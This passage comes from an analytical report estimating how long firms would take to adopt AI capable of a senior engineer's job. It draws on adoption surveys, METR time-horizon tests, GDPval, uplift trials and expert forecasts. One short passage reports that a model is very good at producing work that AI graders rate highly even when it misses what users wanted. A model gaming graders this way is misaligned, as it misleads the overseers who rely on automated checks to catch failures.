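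Adoption speeds differ in other series. Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that 20.3% of firms used AI in 2025 and projects that about 45% will in 2030 unless governments do more to support adoption. The table converts each series into the time until half of all firms have adopted, starting from two different shares of firms on the day of release.

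| Series | k (per year) | Years from 10% to half | Years from 1% to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in OECD countries, any use (projection in Kommersant) | 0.23 | 9.4 | 20 |
| All US firms, any use (Census data from Kent Applied) | 0.50 | 4.4 | 9.2 |
| Companies with revenue above $1 billion, scaling agents (McKinsey) | 0.59 | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| US firms with at least 250 employees, any use (Census averages from Willison) | about 0.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
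| Small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey, any use (The Tribune) | 0.75 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

The insurer's illustrative adoption delay of three years is therefore possible but fast. It requires insurers to adopt about as fast as large firms or keen small ones, and a tenth of them to be ready on the first day. The McKinsey row is the closest match for a large insurer, since scaling agents is closer to production use than trying a chatbot. A median delay of about four years would fit these records better, with longer delays for industries where few firms are ready.

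The delay is longer if firms must fully integrate AI rather than just use it. The small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey passed 50% for any use in about spring 2024. If full integration follows the same curve from its present 15%, half of them will reach it around the end of 2028, nearly five years later. An analyst who estimates the speed of adoption from a survey of any use should therefore not also take the starting share from that survey, because far fewer firms are ready to depend on AI than have tried it.

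Adoption of today's tools may be a poor predictor of how quickly firms would adopt a far more capable system. The simultaneous acceleration among ChatGPT Enterprise customers suggests that firms already set up for AI can move to a better model quickly. A system that could do an engineer's whole job would also save far more than one that helps with documentation. Some firms that now report no AI use may be waiting for such a system.

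On the other hand, k in the Census data has stayed close to 0.5 since 2023 while models improved greatly, so better AI has not yet made new firms adopt it noticeably faster. Chatterji and colleagues also found that large American public companies that had already invested heavily in their organisation and research were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise. The typical buyer had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 at the typical non-buyer. Firms that have not yet adopted AI may be slower because they have fewer people to reorganise the work.

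Companies' plans could give some warning of a change in the speed of adoption. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that at the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and adoption at the end of June matched that figure. The following winter, firms expected 22% adoption within six months, and the readings from May to July 2026 were between 20.6% and 21.8%. If the share of firms planning to adopt AI rose sharply after the release of a highly capable system, a forecaster could shorten the estimated adoption delay months before those firms adopted it.

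## Tests of AI systems against experienced staff

Researchers study whether AI could do an experienced employee's job by giving people and AI systems the same work. This is more direct than using company records, which show how much firms use AI but rarely whether it could do such a job. METR runs the best-known test of this kind, and forecasters often extrapolate its results years ahead.

### How METR measures a time horizon

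*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon as a way to express a model's ability in human terms. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate if METR has no reliable times.
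2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

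The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1/(1 + (L/H)^β)

where L is the task's length, H is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original results for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so (137/25)^β = 4 and β is about 0.81. The same curve reaches 95% at just under 4 minutes and 99% at about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. The half-minute is only an illustration of how fast the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises.

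The choice of success rate can move a forecast by about a year. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, which is a gap of 2.5 doublings, or 10 months if horizons double every four months. Claude Opus 4.6 had a wider gap. Its first estimates, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a gap worth about 15 months. (METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting a few weeks later, which changed its estimates somewhat.)

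An agent with a 50% success rate can succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the insurer ran such an agent twice on each task and someone correctly picked the better attempt, the success rate would rise from 50% to only about 58%. It would rise to 75% if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

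### Why the old suite can't rank the newest models

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks. Only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. The longest horizon estimates remained very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

Newer models complete nearly all the tasks, so their few failures give little evidence of where their limits are. Two models with true horizons of 20 and 60 hours might fail the same few tasks and score almost the same. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

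Longer tasks can extend the scale, but a task's length may no longer indicate how hard it is if an agent can break it into short pieces. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to split up, whereas managers routinely divide several weeks of work among a team. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR employee, predicts that agents will reach a horizon of over 100 hours on this kind of software task by the end of 2026, and suggests that the concept of a time horizon may start to break down at that length.

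METR published an extended task suite in November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. He adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. An error in those estimates would change the measured task length in proportion, so if people need only half the time METR estimates, the models can complete tasks that take a person about half a working week.

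### From three hours to a working month

Forecasters who use time horizons usually pick a target length and count the doublings needed to reach it. Suppose the best model has an 80% horizon of 3 hours and the target is 160 hours, one working month. The horizon has to grow 53-fold, which takes log₂(160/3) ≈ 5.7 doublings. That would take 23 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 40 months if it doubles every seven, the average rate since 2019.

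The extrapolation depends as much on the starting point as on the speed of progress. Naam used data from inside Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of real tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, and got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for errors in the agents' tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. The table repeats the extrapolation from each starting point.

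| 80% horizon at the start | Doublings to 160 hours | Months, doubling every 4 | Months, doubling every 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours, on benchmark tasks | 5.7 | 23 | 40 |
| 16 minutes, on real work at OpenAI | 9.2 | 37 | 65 |
| 9 minutes, on real work at Google | 10.1 | 40 | 70 |

Part of this difference comes from whose time the analyst counts. METR's human testers are skilled but new to the task. An expert who already knows the area can be up to ten times as fast, so a task that takes the expert 16 minutes might take METR's testers more than two and a half hours. Naam acknowledges this, but he finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If unfamiliarity explains a full factor of ten, a three- to fourfold gap remains, or about seven or eight months of progress at the faster rate. For the insurer, however, the expert's time is the relevant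 one, because its senior engineers already know the area they work in.

Naam also argues that progress on real work is slower. The success rates OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks provide a rough check. A logistic curve through each month's two rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2026 and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, which fits Naam's claim. But the 80% figures are much less certain, because they are far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data.

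*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that staff may also have given agents a different mix of tasks over those months as the models improved. If staff began to delegate harder work, the agents improved more than the success rates suggest.

Even an accurate extrapolation would predict only when AI can complete month-long tasks like those in the test. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when software runs the checks. A senior engineer's month is largely messier work, which might include a vague complaint from the claims department, a disagreement with a supplier and a decision to abandon a project.

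The same horizon may not apply to other occupations either. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential growth but different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. At a four-month doubling time, a 100-fold difference, or 6.6 doublings, would put one occupation more than two years behind another.

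### Tests closer to a whole job

The tasks in OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (2025) cover 44 occupations and take a professional about seven hours on average. Experienced practitioners based the tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, on their own jobs. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

In autumn 2025, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of these comparisons. GPT-5.2 later did so in about 71% and GPT-5.4 in about 83%. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, OpenAI was quoting an internal second version of the benchmark by November 2026, so newer scores are not part of the same series.

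A test on complete freelance projects gave a very different result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used 240 projects that freelancers had already done for paying clients, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. An AI agent received the client's brief and files, and evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard. This result dates from October 2025, before most of the progress in the other tests, so it is a baseline and only weak evidence about current systems.

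Research is even harder to test because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided this problem by using "shadow evaluations". They took two good papers that were not yet public and gave AI agents each paper's central question, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original authors graded the results and rejected both of the agents' papers.

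Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors may have favoured their own way of answering the question. They were also unusually well qualified to notice when an experiment that looked finished did not test the idea. A less experienced judge might have accepted the work because the code ran and the paper had the expected sections.

For its November update, METR ran a similar test in its own field, asking models to design new evaluations that its researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. The newest models had improved, though. METR graded Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were clearly below it.

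Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had already included a set of conceptual arguments among the five tasks it used to test Opus 5.5 before release (METR, 2026). There are still too few tests of judgement to fit a trend like the one for time horizons. If models went from clearly below the standard to borderline in a year, they might pass comfortably in another year, or the remaining improvement might be harder.

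### Why the scores differ so much

These results differ mostly because the tests leave different amounts of the job to the AI. GDPval's experts choose the task, gather the files and describe the document they want. GPT-5 did worse when the benchmark's developers removed some of that context from the prompts. A senior employee usually has to find out what is wanted, and from whom, before doing the part that GDPval measures.

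Results also depend on the pass mark. A GDPval entry succeeds if an expert likes it at least as much as one professional's attempt. A freelance project succeeds only if a client would accept the whole delivery, so an otherwise good project can fail because of one missing file.

Task length explains only part of the gap between the GDPval and freelance results. Half of the freelance projects took people less than 12 hours, which is less time than two GDPval tasks take. The best GDPval score at the time was about 48%, so the chance of succeeding at two tasks would be roughly 23% if the results were independent. The actual success rate on freelance projects was 2.5%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work. GDPval's tasks mostly end in documents, slides and spreadsheets, while many freelance projects required three-dimensional models, video or sound, which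 language models handled badly in 2025.

The insurer should therefore not average these scores. Fixing a clearly described bug resembles METR's tasks, and writing a report on the options for a new claims system resembles GDPval's. Deciding whether to replace the claims system is closer to the research questions of Kirgis and colleagues. A senior engineer does all of these, and the proficiency delay ends only when AI can do the last one too.

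### Experiments with experienced developers and support staff

Some researchers randomly decide when people may use AI and measure the effect on their work. These experiments show whether AI can handle conditions that benchmarks leave out, but they cannot show when it will replace a senior employee.

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on 246 tasks from projects they had known for five years on average, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but they thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

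The developers knew their projects so well that AI added little to what they knew. They also had to correct AI-generated code that worked but broke unwritten conventions. At the insurer, a senior engineer who already knows where the old file format matters might fix the export button faster than she could explain the problem to an assistant.

The tools have improved greatly since then. METR (2026) reports a follow-up that began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time AI cut the original group's time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimated reduction for the new developers was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both results are consistent with no effect.

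METR thinks the true gains are larger than measured, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants did not submit tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he left out work that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

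Holding back tasks in this way can hide much of the benefit. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for 30% of them but doesn't speed up the rest. The true saving is 15%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be only about 9%.

A newer METR design avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task and an AI model to use. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so the better model made them 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that model improvements help people work faster, but the participants were given a goal that a computer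 could measure as a single number, so the pilot did not test whether they would have chosen a worthwhile goal themselves.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,179 customer support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies while agents chatted with customers. With it, agents resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced hardly improved. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

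The assistant had learned from thousands of past conversations, including those of the company's best agents, and it passed on some of what they knew. In effect, it replaced about four months of human learning. Support work is well suited to learning from past conversations because the same problems recur and the company knows within minutes whether the customer is satisfied. A senior engineer at the insurer may decide whether to replace a claims system once in ten years, so there is no comparable set of examples to learn from.

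### What experience adds

Senior staff have local knowledge, which METR's hired testers lack and the developers in its trial had. They also contribute judgement about what is worth doing. In a survey reported in the same Russian article, OpenAI's researchers still considered themselves better than AI at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor came from people, although some researchers working on initial training said they had developed ideas together with the company's coding agent. One of them was not at all sure the human advantage would last long.

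These researchers have an obvious interest in believing that their judgement is hard to replace. But the same weakness appeared with different judges in the work of Kirgis and colleagues and in the METR evaluation-design test. Mowshowitz describes a related problem with GPT-6.2 Astra, which can solve extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. He also finds it very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly. This can be more dangerous for a firm than an obvious failure, because the insurer might rely on automated checks to decide which changes need a person's attention.

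Accountability is harder to measure with a benchmark. A failed benchmark task scores zero, but a mistake in the insurer's pricing code can cost far more than the work was worth. Suppose AI takes over tasks that would each cost $1,200 in an engineer's time, and nobody checks the results. If it succeeds at 80% of them, the insurer breaks even when the average failure costs $4,800. At 95%, the break-even cost rises to $22,800. For a task whose failure could cost $1 million, even 99% is far too low, and the insurer will keep a person in charge until it has other ways to limit the damage.

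Tasks within one role therefore require different levels of reliability. AI could take over internal reporting tools at a success rate that would be too risky for pricing. A single date for senior-level performance has to mark when AI can do the most demanding part of the job that the insurer will not reassign.

### Learning on the job

Patel has made the best-known argument that today's models cannot replace experienced staff even if they do well on tests. A new employee is often of little use at first, but she becomes valuable over the following months because she remembers corrections, works out why something failed and learns what her colleagues care about. A language model has much the same ability on its hundredth day as on its first. Its users can rewrite its instructions, but Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once and then writing better notes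 for the next one, instead of letting a student learn by playing.

Most benchmarks don't measure whether a model learns from experience, because each task starts afresh. A model could match the insurer's senior engineer on any single task that is new to both, yet fall behind over a year as the engineer learns from mistakes. Patel thinks companies have given AI so little of their work largely because it lacks this ability, which researchers call continual learning.

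Amodei replied in their February 2026 conversation that models may not need to learn exactly as people do. They begin with far broader knowledge than any new employee, and they can read a large amount of material before they start a task. In programming, much of what an employee would learn over several months is already in the code, which the model can read. He thought broad knowledge and this kind of reading might be enough for most of the economic value. He also thought researchers had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

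His example of how much a model can read was a context of one million tokens, the units in which models process text. That is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Fifty hours is a generous introduction to a new job, but a senior engineer with five years at the insurer has spent about 9,000 hours there. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of those hours taught her nothing new. The difficulty is that someone has to find the right 50 hours of reading among years of tickets and emails.

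The two positions differ mainly on how much of an employee's experience can be written down. An agent can keep notes about the old file format and consult them before every change. It is less clear that notes can capture how a senior engineer senses that a supplier's estimate is too optimistic. But many companies have never tried to record such judgements, and an agent that asks good questions might record more of them than one would expect from the existing documents.

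The insurer could test this itself by giving an AI system comparable work at the beginning and end of six months and letting it store notes and corrections in between. It would have to keep the same model throughout, since any improvement could otherwise come from a new model. If the insurer's engineers had to step in 40 times per hundred changes in the first month and 10 times in the sixth, the system would be learning on the job, however it did so. If the number stayed near 40, the insurer would have to wait for a better model.

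### How copying changes the learning time

If an AI system can share what it learns with its copies, as Patel argues, most copies can skip the months of learning that each new support agent went through. If copying worked perfectly, only the first AI engineer at the insurer would go through a proficiency delay.

Several copies can also learn faster than one by sharing their experience. Suppose an AI engineer needs feedback on 2,000 changes before it understands the insurer's systems, and a person makes about 10 changes a week. One person would take almost four years to make that many. Twenty copies working at the same speed would take ten weeks, and faster copies would take less time.

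But the supply of feedback can limit how fast the copies learn. If the insurer's senior engineers can review 50 changes a week, they need 40 weeks to review 2,000, however many copies are waiting. Automated tests could shorten this, but the system can't learn a convention from the tests if nobody has written it into them. Some lessons also come from events that happen only once a year, such as annual renewals, and twenty copies observing the same renewal still learn about only one set of events.

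These limits apply at the same time, so the longest one determines the delay. In this example, that is 40 weeks of review for ordinary code, and one or two years for pricing code if the insurer wants to observe the system through that many renewals. An illustrative proficiency delay of two years is therefore reasonable for the most sensitive part of the role, but probably too long for the rest.

Copying between companies is more limited. The first insurer would not want to share notes about its contracts and pricing rules with rivals, and most of those notes would be useless to them anyway. Each insurer therefore has to teach the AI system what is specific to that company, just as it does with an experienced engineer hired from a competitor.

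Replacing the model could also force an insurer to repeat some of the work. Written notes can pass to the new model, but anything the old one learned through changes to its own weights might not. The insurer would also have to decide how far the old model's record of safe releases applies to the new one. If the vendor releases a new model every six months and the insurer restarts a one-year trial each time, the trial will never end. The insurer would have to keep the old model until the trial is over, or accept part of the old model's record as evidence about the new one.

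## What surveys and published forecasts say about the gaps

Tests measure the AI that exists now, but most of a delay calculation concerns systems nobody has built and purchases nobody has made, so part of it has to rely on people's predictions. Forecasters rarely predict a delay directly. Most predict the date of a single milestone, so anyone who wants a delay has to subtract one date from another.

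### Why subtracting two dates can mislead

Suppose a forecaster considers three possible futures for the insurance industry.

| Probability | Highly capable system exists | Half of insurers use it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2028 | 2030 | 2 years |
| 20% | 2035 | 2055 | 20 years |
| 40% | 2045 | 2047 | 2 years |

A forecaster's median date is 2035 for the system and 2047 for its use, a difference of 12 years. But the forecaster gives an 80% chance that the delay will be 2 years, so the median delay is 2 years, not 12. The difference between mean dates does equal the mean delay, which here is 5.6 years. But surveys seldom publish mean dates, because a single respondent who answers "never" leaves the mean undefined.

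Asking about the delay itself avoids the problem. For example, if a highly capable system exists at the start of 2030, when will half of insurers use it? The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that came close to this form. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as far in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. In scenarios where AI does better than human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%. This is presumably the superforecasters' figure, since the experts had started at 20%. If so, they thought that even if AI passed a fairly strict threshold for RSI onset, the pace of progress would probably not triple, which suggests a long capability delay.

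### Tasks and occupations in AI Impacts' surveys

The largest gap in any published forecast comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could outperform people at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. AI Impacts collected answers for its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the new dates as 2042 and 2098.

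| Answers collected | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

No respondent stated any of these gaps. The *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked some participants about tasks and others about occupations, so the gap is a difference between two groups' answers.

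The definitions also leave little room for a real delay. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation too. The occupation question was about when occupations would become "fully automatable", and an occupation can be automatable for decades before anyone automates it. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless read the question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would make the gap an adoption delay.

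AI Impacts has never claimed that the gap forecasts a delay. In *2022 AI expert survey results*, it called the two ideas "conceptually similar" and acknowledged that leaving out the occupation answers biased its headline date. Portfolio reports that the newest edition's researchers find the size of the gap unclear and think definitions and wording may contribute to it.

Wording probably explains most of the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey, although ordinary wording effects are smaller. Sarma and colleagues note that different ways of asking about the same definition can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, which would leave more than 50 years. The rest may come from what respondents pictured, such as translation and programming for "every task" and nurses, judges and priests for "every occupation". Some respondents may also have thought that a whole job is harder than its separate tasks, as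 it is for the insurer's senior engineer. If so, the gap partly reflects the proficiency delay, but nobody can tell how many of the years that delay accounts for.

The size of the gap also depends on the chosen probability. In 2023 the researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations, a gap of only ten years.

Curve-fitting adds further uncertainty to the 50% dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst then fits a curve to each person's answers and pools the curves, and both steps require judgement. For example, a respondent's answers might include a 20% chance within 20 years and 35% within 50, but no year for 50%. A lognormal curve through both answers reaches 50% after 108 years. An exponential curve through the later answer reaches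 it after 80 years and misses the earlier answer by only four percentage points. The choice of curve could easily move a 50% date as late as 2116 by decades.

AI Impacts could resolve much of the puzzle by asking the same people both questions, in random order, and having them explain any difference between their answers. Until someone does that, delay calculations should not use the 56-year figure.

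The choice of respondents matters too. For the newest edition, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses. About 10% replied, and it analysed 1,580 of the responses. It sampled people who had published at six venues in 2023. Leading AI companies now publish less there, so the sample probably has too few of their researchers, which could make the forecast dates later. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading laboratories and universities in August and September 2025. The interviewees agreed that AI agents would gradually turn from assistants into autonomous developers but disagreed about what would follow. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the laboratory researchers.

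### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey that began on 20 April 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, AI had to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

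That condition affects how these dates compare with others. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, the year by which it has a 50% chance of arriving is the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast (0.5/0.8), which is later than 2050. Subtracting an ordinary median date from a conditional one therefore underestimates the gap.

The panel also forecast METR's time horizons, and these forecasts are more useful because the same people dated several points on one scale. When the survey began, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling about every seven months, but did not expect 8 hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes 1.2 doublings, so each doubling after 2026 would take about 29 months even if "2030" means January 1. Superforecasters expected 8 hours by 2028 and the public by 2037. The experts may have foreseen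 some obstacle after 2026, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

Some of the institute's results are easy to misread as probabilities. In another round of its expert panel, LEAP, a "rapid" scenario for 2030 received 23%. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, this was the average expert's estimate of the share of panellists who would choose that scenario as the closest match to reality, and the institute corrected its report after a reader objected. An expected share can differ greatly from a probability. If 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" whichever plausible outcome occurred, the expected share would be 23%, but the chance of most panellists choosing it would be zero.

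LEAP asked about adoption, and Portfolio reports that experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The experts expect fairly fast adoption compared with the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, where the share of all work done with AI in 2030 is 12% in the middle case and 30% in the extreme one.

### Rapid progress with small effects on employment

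Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters in a joint project of the institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. According to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, the economists gave an average chance of 47% to "moderate" progress by 2030, which includes semi-autonomous research laboratories. They gave 14% to "rapid" progress, in which AI does years of research in days and can act as independently as a chief executive.

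Their forecasts for work were much less dramatic. About 61.9% of working-age Americans had or were looking for a job, and the economists expected this to fall to 59.3% in 2030 under rapid progress. They expected output to change more. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, reports that economic growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War in the fastest scenarios.

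A long adoption delay would explain the small fall in participation, but there are other possible explanations. If rapid progress arrives in 2029, firms have only a year to respond before the forecast date. The participation rate also doesn't fall when people change jobs or look for new ones. If the insurer handed all its software engineering to AI, the rate would stay the same as long as its former engineers kept looking for work. The forecast is therefore useful to a government planning for unemployment or lower tax revenue, but it is weak evidence of when one role will change.

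In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked a question closer to the insurer's, which was whether people expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. More than half of the staff at Anthropic, where the study originated, expected this, compared with only 5% of American workers. Yet 39% of American adults expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, so much of the public can evidently imagine AI that is brilliant but still unable to do their jobs.

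Anthropic's staff use the strongest models early and work mostly in one unusual company, while the other workers know a much wider range of jobs but probably less about AI. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. The two groups disagreed mainly about how capable AI will become, whereas the people Karger and colleagues surveyed disagreed mainly about its economic effects.

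### Forecasts that name stages

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has two AGI questions with different tests. "Weakly general AI" requires a single system that can pass a text-based imitation test, solve pronoun puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The harder question adds a two-hour adversarial imitation test, strong results in many academic subjects and programming, and the robotic skill to assemble a model car. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second. Neither test includes a month of messy work at a company, and the harder one requires robotic skill that the insurer's software engineer does not need. The four years between the dates reflect the difference between the tests, not the time companies would take to adopt AI.

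Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates a more than 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He argues in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) that the field advances mainly through methodical engineering, with only an occasional radical idea, and that AI can already do most of that engineering. On one Anthropic test, for example, Claude made a small training program run 2.9 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

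Clark also gives evidence on the other side. In early 2026, small models fine-tuned by AI agents scored 25–28% on a set of benchmarks, while versions trained by people scored 51%. When mathematicians used a Gemini system on about 700 open problems, it produced 13 solutions, and they thought one was interesting. Clark leaves open how much of the creative side of research AI can automate. He gives no dates for the effects on other work, but expects fast digital work to be held up by slower steps such as drug trials.

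OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This target differs from a forecast because the company can assign more people and chips to meeting it, and because an ambitious date may help attract staff and investors. The AI Futures Project's dates leave out deliberate slowdowns, so they are not simple predictions either.

| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
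| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| AI Futures Project, two forecasters, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI; general AI with robotics | August 2028; October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines better at every task | 2042 |
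| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Subtracting Clark's date from the institute's gives a capability delay of more than 21 years, but this figure mostly reflects how much the two sources disagree about AI. Clark has not forecast such a delay, and the institute's experts have not accepted his starting date.

The AI Futures Project comes closest to forecasting both the start and the end of the capability delay on one scale, because Lifland and his colleagues model the automation of AI research and of nearly all white-collar work together. Lifland also forecasts a delay directly, without subtracting one date from another, by giving odds for how soon superintelligence will follow the Automated Coder.

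In 2023 Matthew Barnett forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that would greatly raise economic growth, both with and without delays. His central estimate was that training it with the algorithms of the time would take 10³² arithmetic operations, about ten million times as many as GPT-4 needed. He then projected spending, chip prices and algorithms forward. He thought such AI would probably arrive within about 15 years if there were no substantial delays or disasters. After he allowed for regulation, other delays and errors in the model, his median estimate was 20 to 30 years.

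The extra 5 to 15 years are a rare explicit estimate of such obstacles, though they combine real delays with doubts about the model. A critic replied that the effect of regulation varies widely and might well be close to zero, because a few companies could use AI internally before any rule applied. That is another reason to include a legal delay in only some simulation runs. Barnett's final date already includes the time AI takes to spread through the economy, so adding an adoption delay would count that time twice.

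### How the forecasts have fared

Broad surveys have tended to forecast AI capabilities too late. In AI Impacts' surveys, respondents in 2016 put machines that can do every task 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 respondents put them 18 years away. The forecast date moved earlier in every edition. Forecasters who use all the available evidence should revise their dates later about as often as earlier, so repeated revisions toward earlier dates suggest that the original dates were too late. However, the samples changed between editions, and most of the shift happened between 2022 and 2023.

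The Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecasts also look too slow. Those for the end of 2026 implied that time horizons would double every seven months, whereas METR's extended tests in November showed them doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The pilot study's forecast that a threefold speed-up was unlikely has not been proved wrong yet, since the deadline is 2029, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But METR estimates that Anthropic's pace had already about doubled by October 2026.

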